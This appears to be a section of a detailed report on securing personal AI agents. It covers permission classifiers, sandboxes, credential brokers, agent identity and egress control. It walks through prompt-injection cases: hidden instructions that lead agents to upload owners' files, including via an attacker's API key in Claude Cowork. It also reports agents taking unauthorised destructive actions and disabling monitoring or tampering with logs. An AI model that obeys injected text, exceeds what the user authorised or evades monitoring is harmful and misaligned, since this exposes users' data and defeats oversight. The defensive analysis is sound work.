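Anthropic first tested this on 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, trying something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The classifier caught about 83% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses is wide, from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would have about two blocked by mistake.

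The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second look made auto mode much less annoying but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

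besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions. The researchers deliberately made permission unclear by placing things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Some of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, because the harness automatically approves edits inside the project, but the classifier still missed about 70% of those that required a check. The agent was an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model graded its actions with some human checking.

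In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding an approval prompt would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89% to just under 90%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

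| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions by Claude | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The tests used different versions and different tasks, so the rows don't show a trend. They do suggest that the classifier works well on commands that look dangerous to anyone and poorly on commands whose danger depends on exactly what the user allowed. Commands of the second kind may be common for a personal agent. If the purchasing officer asks her agent to tidy up the supplier folder, it isn't clear whether she has agreed to let it delete last year's quotes.

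Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action as serious as damaging a live system, without the user explicitly asking for it, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work, and a model graded the sessions.

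Much of the protection against prompt injection seems to come from the main model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode's classifier had little left to stop. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19% with full access to 5.8%.

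Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. This should help office workers more than developers, since it removes questions that office workers had no way to answer. But Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. If the classifier misses one dangerous command in ten, the sandbox determines how much damage that command can do.

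### Virtual machines and security monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' laptops. It monitors which programs start, which files they change and where they connect, and it alerts the security team when something resembles an attack. If an agent in a process sandbox runs a suspicious program, EDR can monitor it much as it would any other program on the laptop.

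A virtual machine hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The software detected only a single hypervisor process, whether the agent was renaming invoices or running malware. A company that has to show auditors what happens on every laptop might reject the product for this reason, even though the virtual machine protects the laptop better than a process sandbox would.

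Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a malicious invoice hijacks the purchasing officer's agent, someone who reads the log later can learn what happened but can't stop it. Some sandboxes provide even less. Prasakis compared five microVM sandboxes for Macs and found that only Docker's showed the user which sites the agent had contacted.

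An agent with full control of its virtual machine might be able to turn off monitoring software that a company installs there, and recent audits have found agents that disabled monitoring or tampered with logs, according to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a second virtual machine beside the agent's that checks and records every file and network request. The processor's hardware keeps the two machines apart, so an agent that takes over its own machine can't alter the record. In tests on a small development board, file access and short network messages became less than 15% slower, and network bandwidth fell by half or more.

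Airlock is a research prototype, and its log would show only what crosses between the two machines, not everything the agent computed or why it made a request that the rules allowed. In practice, most companies will probably have to choose between a process sandbox that existing tools can watch and a virtual machine with delayed logs. The virtual machine seems better for office workers, because its boundary limits the damage from the start, whereas an alert arrives only after the agent has done something suspicious. A company with a strong security team and mostly technical users could reasonably choose the process sandbox.

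### NVIDIA's list of controls

How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. For example, a container that can write to the owner's whole home folder protects very little of it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the settings that the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers most important for coding agents. It treats three as mandatory and recommends six more.

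| Control | Status | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known destinations | Mandatory | Stolen data leaving, and an attacker controlling the machine remotely |
| Block writing outside the project folder | Mandatory | Malicious code in files that the computer runs automatically |
| Block writing to any agent configuration file | Mandatory | New hooks, skills or tools that run outside the sandbox |
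| Block reading outside the project folder | Recommended | Exposure of keys and private documents |
| Sandbox the whole coding program and everything it starts, under its own user account where possible | Recommended | Escape through a hook or tool that the sandbox didn't cover |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Damage to the host through a kernel flaw |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | One approval that covers many later actions |
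| Add secrets to requests without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Theft of passwords and keys |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A build-up of old code and secrets |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits, because an agent program that checks each command loses control once the command starts. For example, a list of permitted commands might include a tool that runs a project's tests, but the tests can start any other program. A process sandbox restricts those programs too.

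NVIDIA's strictest rule is that the agent must never change configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that the user should make any changes by hand. This is sensible because people approve nearly every prompt, and one careless approval could otherwise let the agent install a hook that runs outside the sandbox whenever the user opens the project.

For other files and connections, NVIDIA suggests four levels. At the first, the company blocks access to the most sensitive files, and no employee can override the block. The second lets the agent read and write freely in its own folder, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions that the work requires, such as reading one key. The fourth requires a new approval each time for anything else. This last level can only work if requests are rare, because an owner who received fifty a day would soon approve them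 as automatically as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

The list would need some changes for an agent that handles someone's mail and personal files. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project folder, and Claude Code's sandbox allows them by default. A coding agent often needs to read tools and libraries elsewhere on the computer, and strict network rules may stop it from sending out anything private it finds. But an agent with access to email can attach a tax return to a message and send it through an approved mail server. For a personal agent, blocking those reads should therefore also be mandatory. Cowork's virtual machine comes closer to this, since the rest of the computer isn't visible inside it.

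Most people probably don't use any of these controls. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, a third of them security professionals, and found that only 26 ran their agents in a sandbox. Another 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried. Of those who had never tried, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey was small and informal, and he recruited people through his own contacts. But a group with this many security professionals probably uses sandboxes more than most people do.

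The survey also suggests why people stop using sandboxes. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 had to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Prasakis built a microVM sandbox called SideKernel in response. It makes the current folder available automatically and lets the agent request other files, which the owner approves one at a time. This is convenient, but it also lets the agent read, change or delete anything in the current folder.

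Zheng and colleagues try to help non-technical users with a skill that sets some of OpenClaw's security options for them. In tests they cite by Shan and colleagues, OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios, so even partial help could matter. But an owner who installs such a skill has to trust whoever wrote it and can't easily check what it changed. Someone like the accountant would be safer with a product that comes with its sandbox already on, shares only the folders she picks and never asks her to judge a shell command.

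## Where should the agent's control loop and credentials be kept?

A sandbox only protects what is outside it. If a developer stores the purchasing officer's mail password in the same virtual machine as the scripts her agent writes, a malicious script can read the password, however strong the virtual machine is. The developer therefore has to decide what goes into the sandbox as well as which kind to use. The control loop can run in the sandbox with the scripts, or on another machine that sends commands to the sandbox. The credentials can be kept in either place or somewhere else.

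### What an attacker gains by taking over the sandbox

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes both arrangements. A developer can install the whole agent in the sandbox, where the user's messages reach it over the network. This is much like running an agent on a laptop, so existing agent programs work with few changes. Alternatively, the loop can run on a server or the owner's computer and use the sandbox as a tool. When the model calls this tool to run a script, the loop sends the script to the sandbox and gets the output back.

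Suppose a malicious invoice hijacks the agent while it compares prices, giving the attacker control of everything in the sandbox. If the control loop is inside, the attacker can normally read the key it uses to call the model and any other credentials stored there. They can also copy the agent's instructions and conversation, and may be able to change the loop's program so that it skips an approval or leaves an action out of the log. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what their team at Microsoft learned from a year of running an agent with access to live cloud systems. The team assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and can bypass any control within its reach with a single tool call.

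Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who objects that with the loop inside the sandbox, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If the agent has a tool for fetching web pages, the sandbox has to allow web access, and every script the model writes can use it too. With the loop outside, the developer can give the web tool internet access without also giving it to the scripts.

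If the control loop runs outside the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the sandbox gets the files in the workspace and whatever network access the sandbox allows. To reach the officer's calendar, they have to manipulate the model, for example by putting an instruction in a script's output. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, therefore advises developers to treat all output from a sandbox as untrusted.

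| | Loop inside the sandbox | Loop outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The attacker gets any that the loop stores | The attacker gets none, unless the developer put some in the sandbox |
| Other tools | The attacker can use them directly | The attacker has to manipulate the model into using them |
| Approvals and logs | The attacker may be able to change them | The loop keeps them out of reach |
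| Conversation | The attacker can read it | The attacker sees only what the loop sends in |
| After a crash | The loop stops too | The loop gets an error and can start a new sandbox |

A crash can still destroy work when the loop runs outside the workspace. OpenAI's software for building agents saves the loop's state, including the conversation and any approvals, separately from the contents of the workspace. A developer who saved only the loop's state would keep the conversation about the price comparison but lose the half-finished spreadsheet.

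The loop may also repeat an action. If the sandbox crashes just after a script has emailed the supplier, the loop receives only an error. The model may then run the script again, sending the supplier a second email. To avoid this, the loop needs a record of sent emails that survives the crash.

Chase gives network delay as the main drawback of an outside loop. An extra 50 milliseconds per command would add 10 seconds to a job with 200 commands. But the model usually has to reply before each command, and at half a second to three seconds per reply, those replies would take about two to ten minutes. For most office work, the delay is probably too small to decide where the loop should go. The extra programming for an outside loop may matter more, and OpenAI describes an inside loop as convenient for prototypes.

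### Claude Cowork moved its loop out

Claude Cowork began with the loop inside its virtual machine but kept the user's credentials outside, in the computer's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. The virtual machine gets only a limited token for each session, and cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's login. An attacker who took over the virtual machine couldn't steal the login, so a developer can keep credentials safe without moving the loop out of the virtual machine.

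Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine for reliability. Before, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and the user couldn't ask Claude what had gone wrong. Now Claude can still answer and help fix the problem.

Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can reach. But unlike the new design and Claude Code, the original design had no process outside its boundary that could let a command run without those limits.

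Anthropic's reason is convincing for code that the agent runs, but it doesn't cover the loop itself. If the loop has a bug in how it handles a malicious tool result, an attacker could now exploit it on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine. The change still seems sensible for a product that office workers have to rely on, as long as the loop can't run shell commands on the computer. Anthropic also moved the user's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit there and partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer.

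### Managed Agents keep three parts separate

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, originally had a weaker design than Cowork's because its containers held credentials as well as the control loop. An attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them tasks.

The engineers separated the session log, the loop and the sandbox, and put the credentials in a vault that the sandbox can't reach. They considered narrower tokens insufficient, because limiting access relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with it, and the guess may be wrong for the next model. When Claude calls a tool through MCP, a proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. The loop never sees the credential, so an attacker who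 took over the loop could misuse the session but couldn't copy the user's login.

For Git, the standard tool for managing code, Anthropic instead uses an access token to copy the repository into the sandbox when the sandbox starts. It then sets up the copy so that later uploads and downloads work without Claude handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is stored afterwards. Git often keeps its connection settings in a plain text file beside the code. If the token were in that file, any script in the sandbox could read it, so a developer who copies this method should check where the token is stored.

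If a sandbox fails, the loop reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a new sandbox. If the loop fails, the service starts another, which reads the log and continues from the last recorded event.

The separation also made the service faster. Every session used to wait for a container, even if it never ran any code. Now the loop starts a container only when Claude needs one. The median wait for the first word of a reply fell by about 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%.

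### One agent for many engineers

Mendral runs one agent for dozens of engineers at one organisation, who use it to investigate failures in their software. In *Multi-Player Agents Don't Fit in the Sandbox*, Luzzardi explains why the company keeps the agent's control loop outside the sandbox. Some of the reasons would apply to any agent. For example, this setup keeps credentials away from the model's code and lets the sandbox pause while the agent waits for a test to finish. Mendral's sandboxes resume in 25 milliseconds, so pausing them adds almost no delay.

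The reason specific to a shared agent is memory. If the agent learns on Monday that a team always releases its software from a particular branch, it should be able to use that information on Tuesday when another engineer on the team asks for help. Most agent programs keep their memory and skills in local files. If the loop and its files were inside a sandbox, what the agent learned on Monday would be stored only in that sandbox, and Mendral would have to copy it to all the others. Three engineers investigating the same incident could each be working from an outdated copy, and the system would have to reconcile their changes afterward.

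Mendral therefore keeps memory and skills in a database that every session in the organisation uses. The model still reads and writes them as ordinary files. The loop checks the path in each request, then sends requests for workspace files to the sandbox and requests for memories or skills to the database. Luzzardi prefers this to separate memory tools because extra tools make it harder for the model to choose the right one, and because AI companies have probably trained their models on plain file commands.

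Shell commands bypass the routing. The loop can send a request to the database when the model opens a skill with its file-reading tool, but a shell command that searches the skills folder runs in the sandbox, where that folder doesn't exist. Mendral tells the model not to run such commands and checks each command for the affected paths, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is completely reliable. For example, a script could build the path from pieces as it runs, and a check of the command's text would miss it.

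This doesn't expose anyone's data, because the shell can't reach the database, but it can still cause mistakes. The agent might conclude that the team has no instructions for an incident, or save a lesson to a file that disappears with the sandbox.

Two sessions can also change the same memory at once. Mendral keeps whichever version arrives last, so one engineer's correction can erase another's. Luzzardi expects this to cause problems eventually but has no better answer yet.

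A personal agent has less need for such a database. It has only one user, so it can copy its memory files out of the sandbox at the end of each session. But if the purchasing officer's agent prepares her morning briefing while she is chatting with it on her phone, the two sessions can overwrite each other's notes in the same way.

### A calendar request through a credential broker

LangChain describes two ways to use a password-protected service without putting the password in the sandbox. It recommends keeping the whole tool outside, so when the model issues a tool call to change a calendar, the control loop makes the change. This works well for single actions, but sometimes a script in the sandbox needs to call the service directly, for example to search six months of meetings for every visit from one supplier. The developer can then use a credential broker, which holds the secrets outside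 the sandbox and adds them only to requests that it permits.

Suppose the purchasing officer asks her agent to move Thursday's supplier meeting, and the agent writes a script to do it. A broker could handle the request as follows.

1. The script addresses the change to the calendar service and includes no password or token. The sandbox's network rules send the request to the broker.
2. The broker works out from the connection which session sent the request. It doesn't rely on a name that the script supplies, because a script could supply someone else's. It confirms that the session belongs to the officer's agent and that nobody has cancelled it.
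3. The broker checks the destination and the method, which is the part of a web request that distinguishes reading from changing or deleting. This agent may read and change events in her calendar but may not delete them.
4. The broker obtains a token that works only for the calendar service and expires in five minutes. It adds the token to the request and sends it on.
5. The calendar service makes the change. The broker records the session, the action and the result, and returns the reply to the script without the token.

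If an injected instruction takes over the script, the broker stops some attacks and not others:

| What the script tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the calendar token | The sandbox doesn't contain it |
| Send a request to the attacker's server, hoping the broker will add the token | The broker refuses the destination |
| Delete Thursday's meetings | The broker refuses the method |
| Move the supplier meeting to the wrong day | The request goes through |
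| Add the attacker as a guest to every meeting | The request goes through |

Adding a guest is an ordinary change to an event, but it could give the attacker the time, place and description of every meeting. A stricter broker could check the contents of each request and refuse guests from outside the firm. That would work for the payroll officer, but the purchasing officer often invites suppliers, so the broker would have to block her normal work or let the attack through. A limit on changes per hour would at least slow the attacker.

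The five-minute expiry doesn't help here, because the broker obtains a new token whenever the script makes another permitted request. It helps only against an attacker who has stolen a token.

Developers disagree about whether a short-lived token may ever enter the sandbox, and LangChain says it may not. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, prefers a broker and would never give an agent a long-lived secret, but he accepts that a short-lived token can be made safer. He advises checking that there is no refresh token beside it, since an attacker could use that to obtain new tokens, and tying the token to one machine so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

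LangChain's rule seems better for a mailbox. At ten messages a second, an attacker with a copied five-minute token could take 3,000 messages, and could do so from anywhere if the token isn't tied to a machine. A hijacked script could read the same 3,000 through a broker, but only from inside the sandbox. The broker would record each request, and network rules could stop the messages from leaving.

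Thakker also lists ways to build a broker badly. If it adds credentials to any request the agent makes, it becomes a confused deputy itself. If all agents share one credential behind it, the logs can't show which of them acted. And if the secrets are on the same machine as the agent, the broker has moved them without isolating them. A broker also concentrates authority. An attacker who took over a broker with credentials for 1,000 personal agents would have access to all 1,000 mailboxes, the danger the firm wanted to avoid by giving each employee a separate agent.

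### Whose identity should a personal agent use?

A broker must determine whose permissions to use. When the agent changes the calendar, the calendar service could treat the change as the officer's own or treat the agent as a separate party she has authorised.

If the agent inherits its user's permissions, nobody has to set anything up. It can do whatever the user can do, including tasks nobody thought of in advance, and it works with services that weren't designed for agents. This is an advantage for a personal assistant, which is useful partly because its job is loosely defined.

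Thakker rules out letting an agent use a person's login. The agent would get access to everything the person can reach, and nobody could tell their actions apart. If a purchasing officer's agent deleted a contract, the log would show her name, just as it would if she had deleted it herself. The firm also couldn't cut off the agent without locking her out of her own account.

Giving the agent its own identity avoids these problems but creates another if the service checks only the agent's permissions. Suppose the officer moves to the sales department and loses access to supplier contracts. Her agent may still have access, so she could read them by asking it.

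Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a combination of the two, like the one that token exchange makes possible on a shared service. The agent may do only what both parties may do:

permitted actions = owner's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

| Action | Officer | Agent | Agent acting for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change her calendar | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approve a payment | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
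| Read supplier contracts after she changes jobs | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

In Red Hat's design, a policy engine outside the agents works out where permissions overlap, and the agents don't hold tokens or check permissions themselves. An agent's identity can therefore belong to the system around the model, and the model doesn't need a credential that an attacker could steal.

Thakker recommends the combination whenever an agent does a task for one person, but says an agent that does a job for the business should act under its own identity alone. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets from every customer, so it doesn't act for any particular employee. He also recommends separating the permission to propose a change from the permission to apply it. The purchasing officer's agent could then draft an order, and she would place it herself.

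Anthropic hasn't settled the general question of whether an agent should use its own identity or its user's. It expects the answer to be a blend of the two, and Cowork's separate session token is already a partial step toward that. For an employer that controls its own login system, the blend is clearly better than having the agent inherit the user's identity, because it keeps most of the usefulness and makes the agent's access easy to revoke.

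It does create more identities to manage. If each person in the firm of 1,000 had one agent, the firm would have 2,000 identities. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists several resulting risks, including identities that remain after their agents are retired and unused credentials that an attacker could find. An agent can also gain new capabilities while its permissions stay the same, so access that was once harmless may become dangerous.

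*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) treats an agent's authority and its location as separate choices, so an agent on its owner's laptop can have its own identity. But if the agent runs under the owner's ordinary account without a sandbox, it can probably use the browser in which she is already signed in, and its separate identity then does very little to limit what it can do.

### NIST's project on agent identity

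The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for this problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project began in February 2026 with NCCoE's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NCCoE asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. It received more than 600 responses.

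In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of inheriting them. It opposes shared passwords, long-lived keys and running agents under a person's local account, and warns against relying too heavily on approval prompts. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

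The newest guidance is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of ten principles that NIST published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for every agent to have a distinct identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should record the agent's actions in a log the agent can't alter, and keep the rules about what an agent may do separate from the agent's own decisions. A credential broker outside the sandbox fits the last two requirements well, because it applies the rules and keeps the log where the agent can't reach them.

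NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

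Consumer agents are a harder case because an online shop, unlike an employer, can't register the agents its users bring. It has no control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. *Back to the Future* mentions early work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user. The paper predicts that people will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the safe method is also easy.

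Even a reliable identity doesn't show that the owner wanted a particular action. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports how Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed what governments can check before they let an agent act for a citizen. She rated their ability to confirm who approved an action as strong and their ability to confirm whom the agent represents as partial. Checking that a specific action is within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

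NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission in much more detail than "change events". The purchasing officer's agent could get a token that allowed it only to move Thursday's supplier meeting, without adding guests. But if the model writes the request after reading a malicious email, the request may include permission to do what the attacker wants. To catch this, the officer would have to confirm the details herself, which is practical for one meeting but not for every action in a working day.

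## How can a personal agent be stopped from sending its owner's data out?

The purchasing officer's agent can open her files, read mail from suppliers she has never met and send replies, so all three parts of the lethal trifecta are inside its sandbox. A thief can therefore steal a file without breaking out of the sandbox, by sending an email that tricks the agent into attaching the file to a reply.

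Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, describe how an attacker can get OpenClaw to send out its owner's data. An owner asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to upload a local configuration file, supposedly to check that the information is accurate. The agent can do this with the tools it needs for legitimate work. An attacker can also split a theft into steps, so that the agent reads the key to the owner's servers, compresses it and posts it to a website. Each step is routine for an agent, so a filter that judges one step at a time may let all three through.

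### Domain lists and the Claude Cowork disclosure

Egress control limits where and how data may be sent out. In the simplest form, the owner or developer lists the domains the agent may contact, and a proxy outside the model blocks every other connection. This would stop both thefts Ying and colleagues describe, as long as the attacker's server isn't on the list.

But the attacker may be able to collect the data at a domain on the list. Someone outside Anthropic reported such a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so its proxy allowed the API's domain. Anthropic describes the attack as follows.

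1. A malicious file was in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. It contained hidden instructions and an API key, a secret code that determines which account a request belongs to. The key belonged to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. Claude called Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found Anthropic's domain on its list and let the request through.
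5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The virtual machine worked as designed throughout. Anthropic couldn't block the domain, and its servers couldn't identify the malicious requests because requests from Cowork look the same as those from any other program. Anthropic therefore put another proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the API only if it carries the session's own token. A hijacked agent might still upload a file with that token, but the file should go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't get it. The new proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine might be able to disable it.

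Anthropic now thinks of the list of allowed domains as a grant of capabilities, rather than as a filter on destinations as it used to. Allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. Suppose the purchasing officer's firm permits a file-sharing site so that her agent can download suppliers' catalogues. The agent can probably upload files to the site too, and an attacker can open an account there as easily as a supplier can.

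### Checks on the account, the method and the content

A proxy can check more than the domain, though each check leaves a gap.

| What the proxy checks | Example of a rule | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Contact only the mail server and five suppliers' sites | Uploads to an attacker's account on a permitted site |
| Account | Accept only the session's own token | Data that the agent sends from the owner's account, such as an email |
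| Method | Allow downloads but not uploads | Data written into the address of a web page |
| Content | Refuse messages that contain a tax number | The same number in encoded form |

Cowork's repair checks the account, which works because the attacker needed a different account to receive the files. It would do little for email, where the agent can write to the attacker from the owner's real account. A mail server delivers to any address, so a rule that allows the mail server has to be combined with a rule on recipients.

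Many tasks only require the agent to read, but it can leak data even while reading. For example, it can request a page whose address contains the owner's salary, and whoever runs the site can find the salary in its records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that the agent composed itself. This would prevent most of these leaks, but the agent could no longer search a site by putting its own words in the address.

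Checks on the content of outgoing data are the easiest to evade. The prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise told Claude to encode the login keys before sending them, so a filter looking for the keys in their usual form would have missed them. A filter also can't reliably recognise a confidential contract from a summary of it. Still, the checks have to happen before the data leaves because, as Anthropic points out, the log of a successful theft contains only an authorised request that went through.

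### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to divide the work so that no agent has all three parts of the trifecta. One agent reads untrusted content but has no access to private data. A second has the private data but can't communicate freely.

Suppose the purchasing officer wants to compare a new supplier's offer with last year's prices. The reading agent opens the supplier's email and website and fills in a form with fields for the unit price, currency and delivery time in days. The private agent receives the form, compares it with last year's invoices and shows her the result. If the email contains an instruction to forward last year's contracts, the reading agent has none to forward. The instruction also can't reach the private agent, because it doesn't fit into any of the fields.

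This depends on ordinary code checking the form, so that a price must be a number and a currency must come from a fixed list. If a developer adds a field for general remarks, an attacker can put an instruction in it. Anthropic describes this kind of separation as a tradeoff. A sub-agent can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but the system may then trust that output more than the original email because it came from one of its own agents.

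The reading agent can also leak its assignment. If the officer asks it to find a replacement supplier before the firm cancels the current contract, its searches could reveal the plan to cancel. To prevent this, she would have to leave the reason out of the request.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned separation into a rule for developers. Until they can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

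Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message designed to hijack it. There are three ways to remove one of the properties, and each would affect the purchasing officer differently.

| What the agent gives up | How the attack fails | What it would mean for the purchasing officer |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from unknown senders | The agent never reads the spam | It can't handle offers from new suppliers |
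| Private data | There is nothing valuable to steal | It can research suppliers but can't consult old invoices |
| Free communication | It can send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It can prepare any reply, but she has to check those to new suppliers |

Only the third suits her job. An agent can also change its properties during a session if the change goes one way. It could first research suppliers on the open web, then lose its means of communication before opening the invoices. Any hostile text it had picked up would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

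The rule is easier to remember and check than a long list of controls. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls it a good starting point but not enough, and recommends that developers also map every data source, model and tool in a workflow and how data moves between them. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent that reads strangers' mail and can't send anything may still falsely tell the purchasing officer that a supplier has changed its bank account. If she believes it and pays the next invoice to the new account, the firm could lose more than it would from a stolen email. Meta itself says the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes, and adds that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

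Counting properties by session leaves another gap. A reading session might save a supplier's document to a folder, and a later session with private data and a mail account might open it. If the developer counted the saved file as trusted, neither session would seem to break the rule. To close the gap, the system has to record where the file came from.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along whenever the agent copies, summarises or combines it with other data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for who may read the data and another for whether it comes from a trusted source.

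Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, only the readers common to both may read z:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The system then lets the agent send z to a group of recipients Q only if all of them are permitted readers:

Q ⊆ R(z)

Suppose a stranger claiming to work for the tax office emails the purchasing officer and asks for a copy of her tax return. The return's readers are the officer and her tax adviser. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, so this email's readers are the officer and the stranger.

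| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Tax return | Officer, adviser |
| Stranger's email | Officer, stranger |
| Reply that draws on both | Officer |

If the agent obeys the email and attaches the return, the system blocks the message because the stranger isn't one of the return's permitted readers. If the agent types her income into the reply instead, the system blocks that too, because only the officer is permitted to read the figure. Encoding the figure doesn't help the attacker, since the label depends on where the data came from, not what it looks like. The system also doesn't have to determine whether the email is genuine.

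The same rule blocks some reasonable actions. If the officer wants her adviser's opinion of the email, the agent can't forward it, because the adviser wasn't one of the original recipients. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a message if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent decided to send it before any untrusted text reached the model that makes the decisions. The agent can then forward the email at the officer's request, as long as that model hasn't read it.

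The second reason depends on the owner's messages being safe. It wouldn't have stopped the attack in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the employee had pasted in the harmful instruction as their own request. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can require both conditions. The login keys would then not have been sent out, because only the employee was permitted to read them. But the officer would have to edit the list of readers before she could send her tax return to a new adviser.

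Labels also miss what an attacker can learn from the agent's decisions. Suppose the officer tells her agent to accept an offer if it is within a secret budget and to decline it otherwise. The reply contains only "accepted" or "declined", and neither word comes from the budget file. But a supplier that can keep submitting offers could work out the budget by halving the remaining range each time. If there are 1,000 possible budgets, about ten offers are enough. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because a rule strict enough to prevent it would block most of an agent's useful actions.

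### CaMeL and its successors

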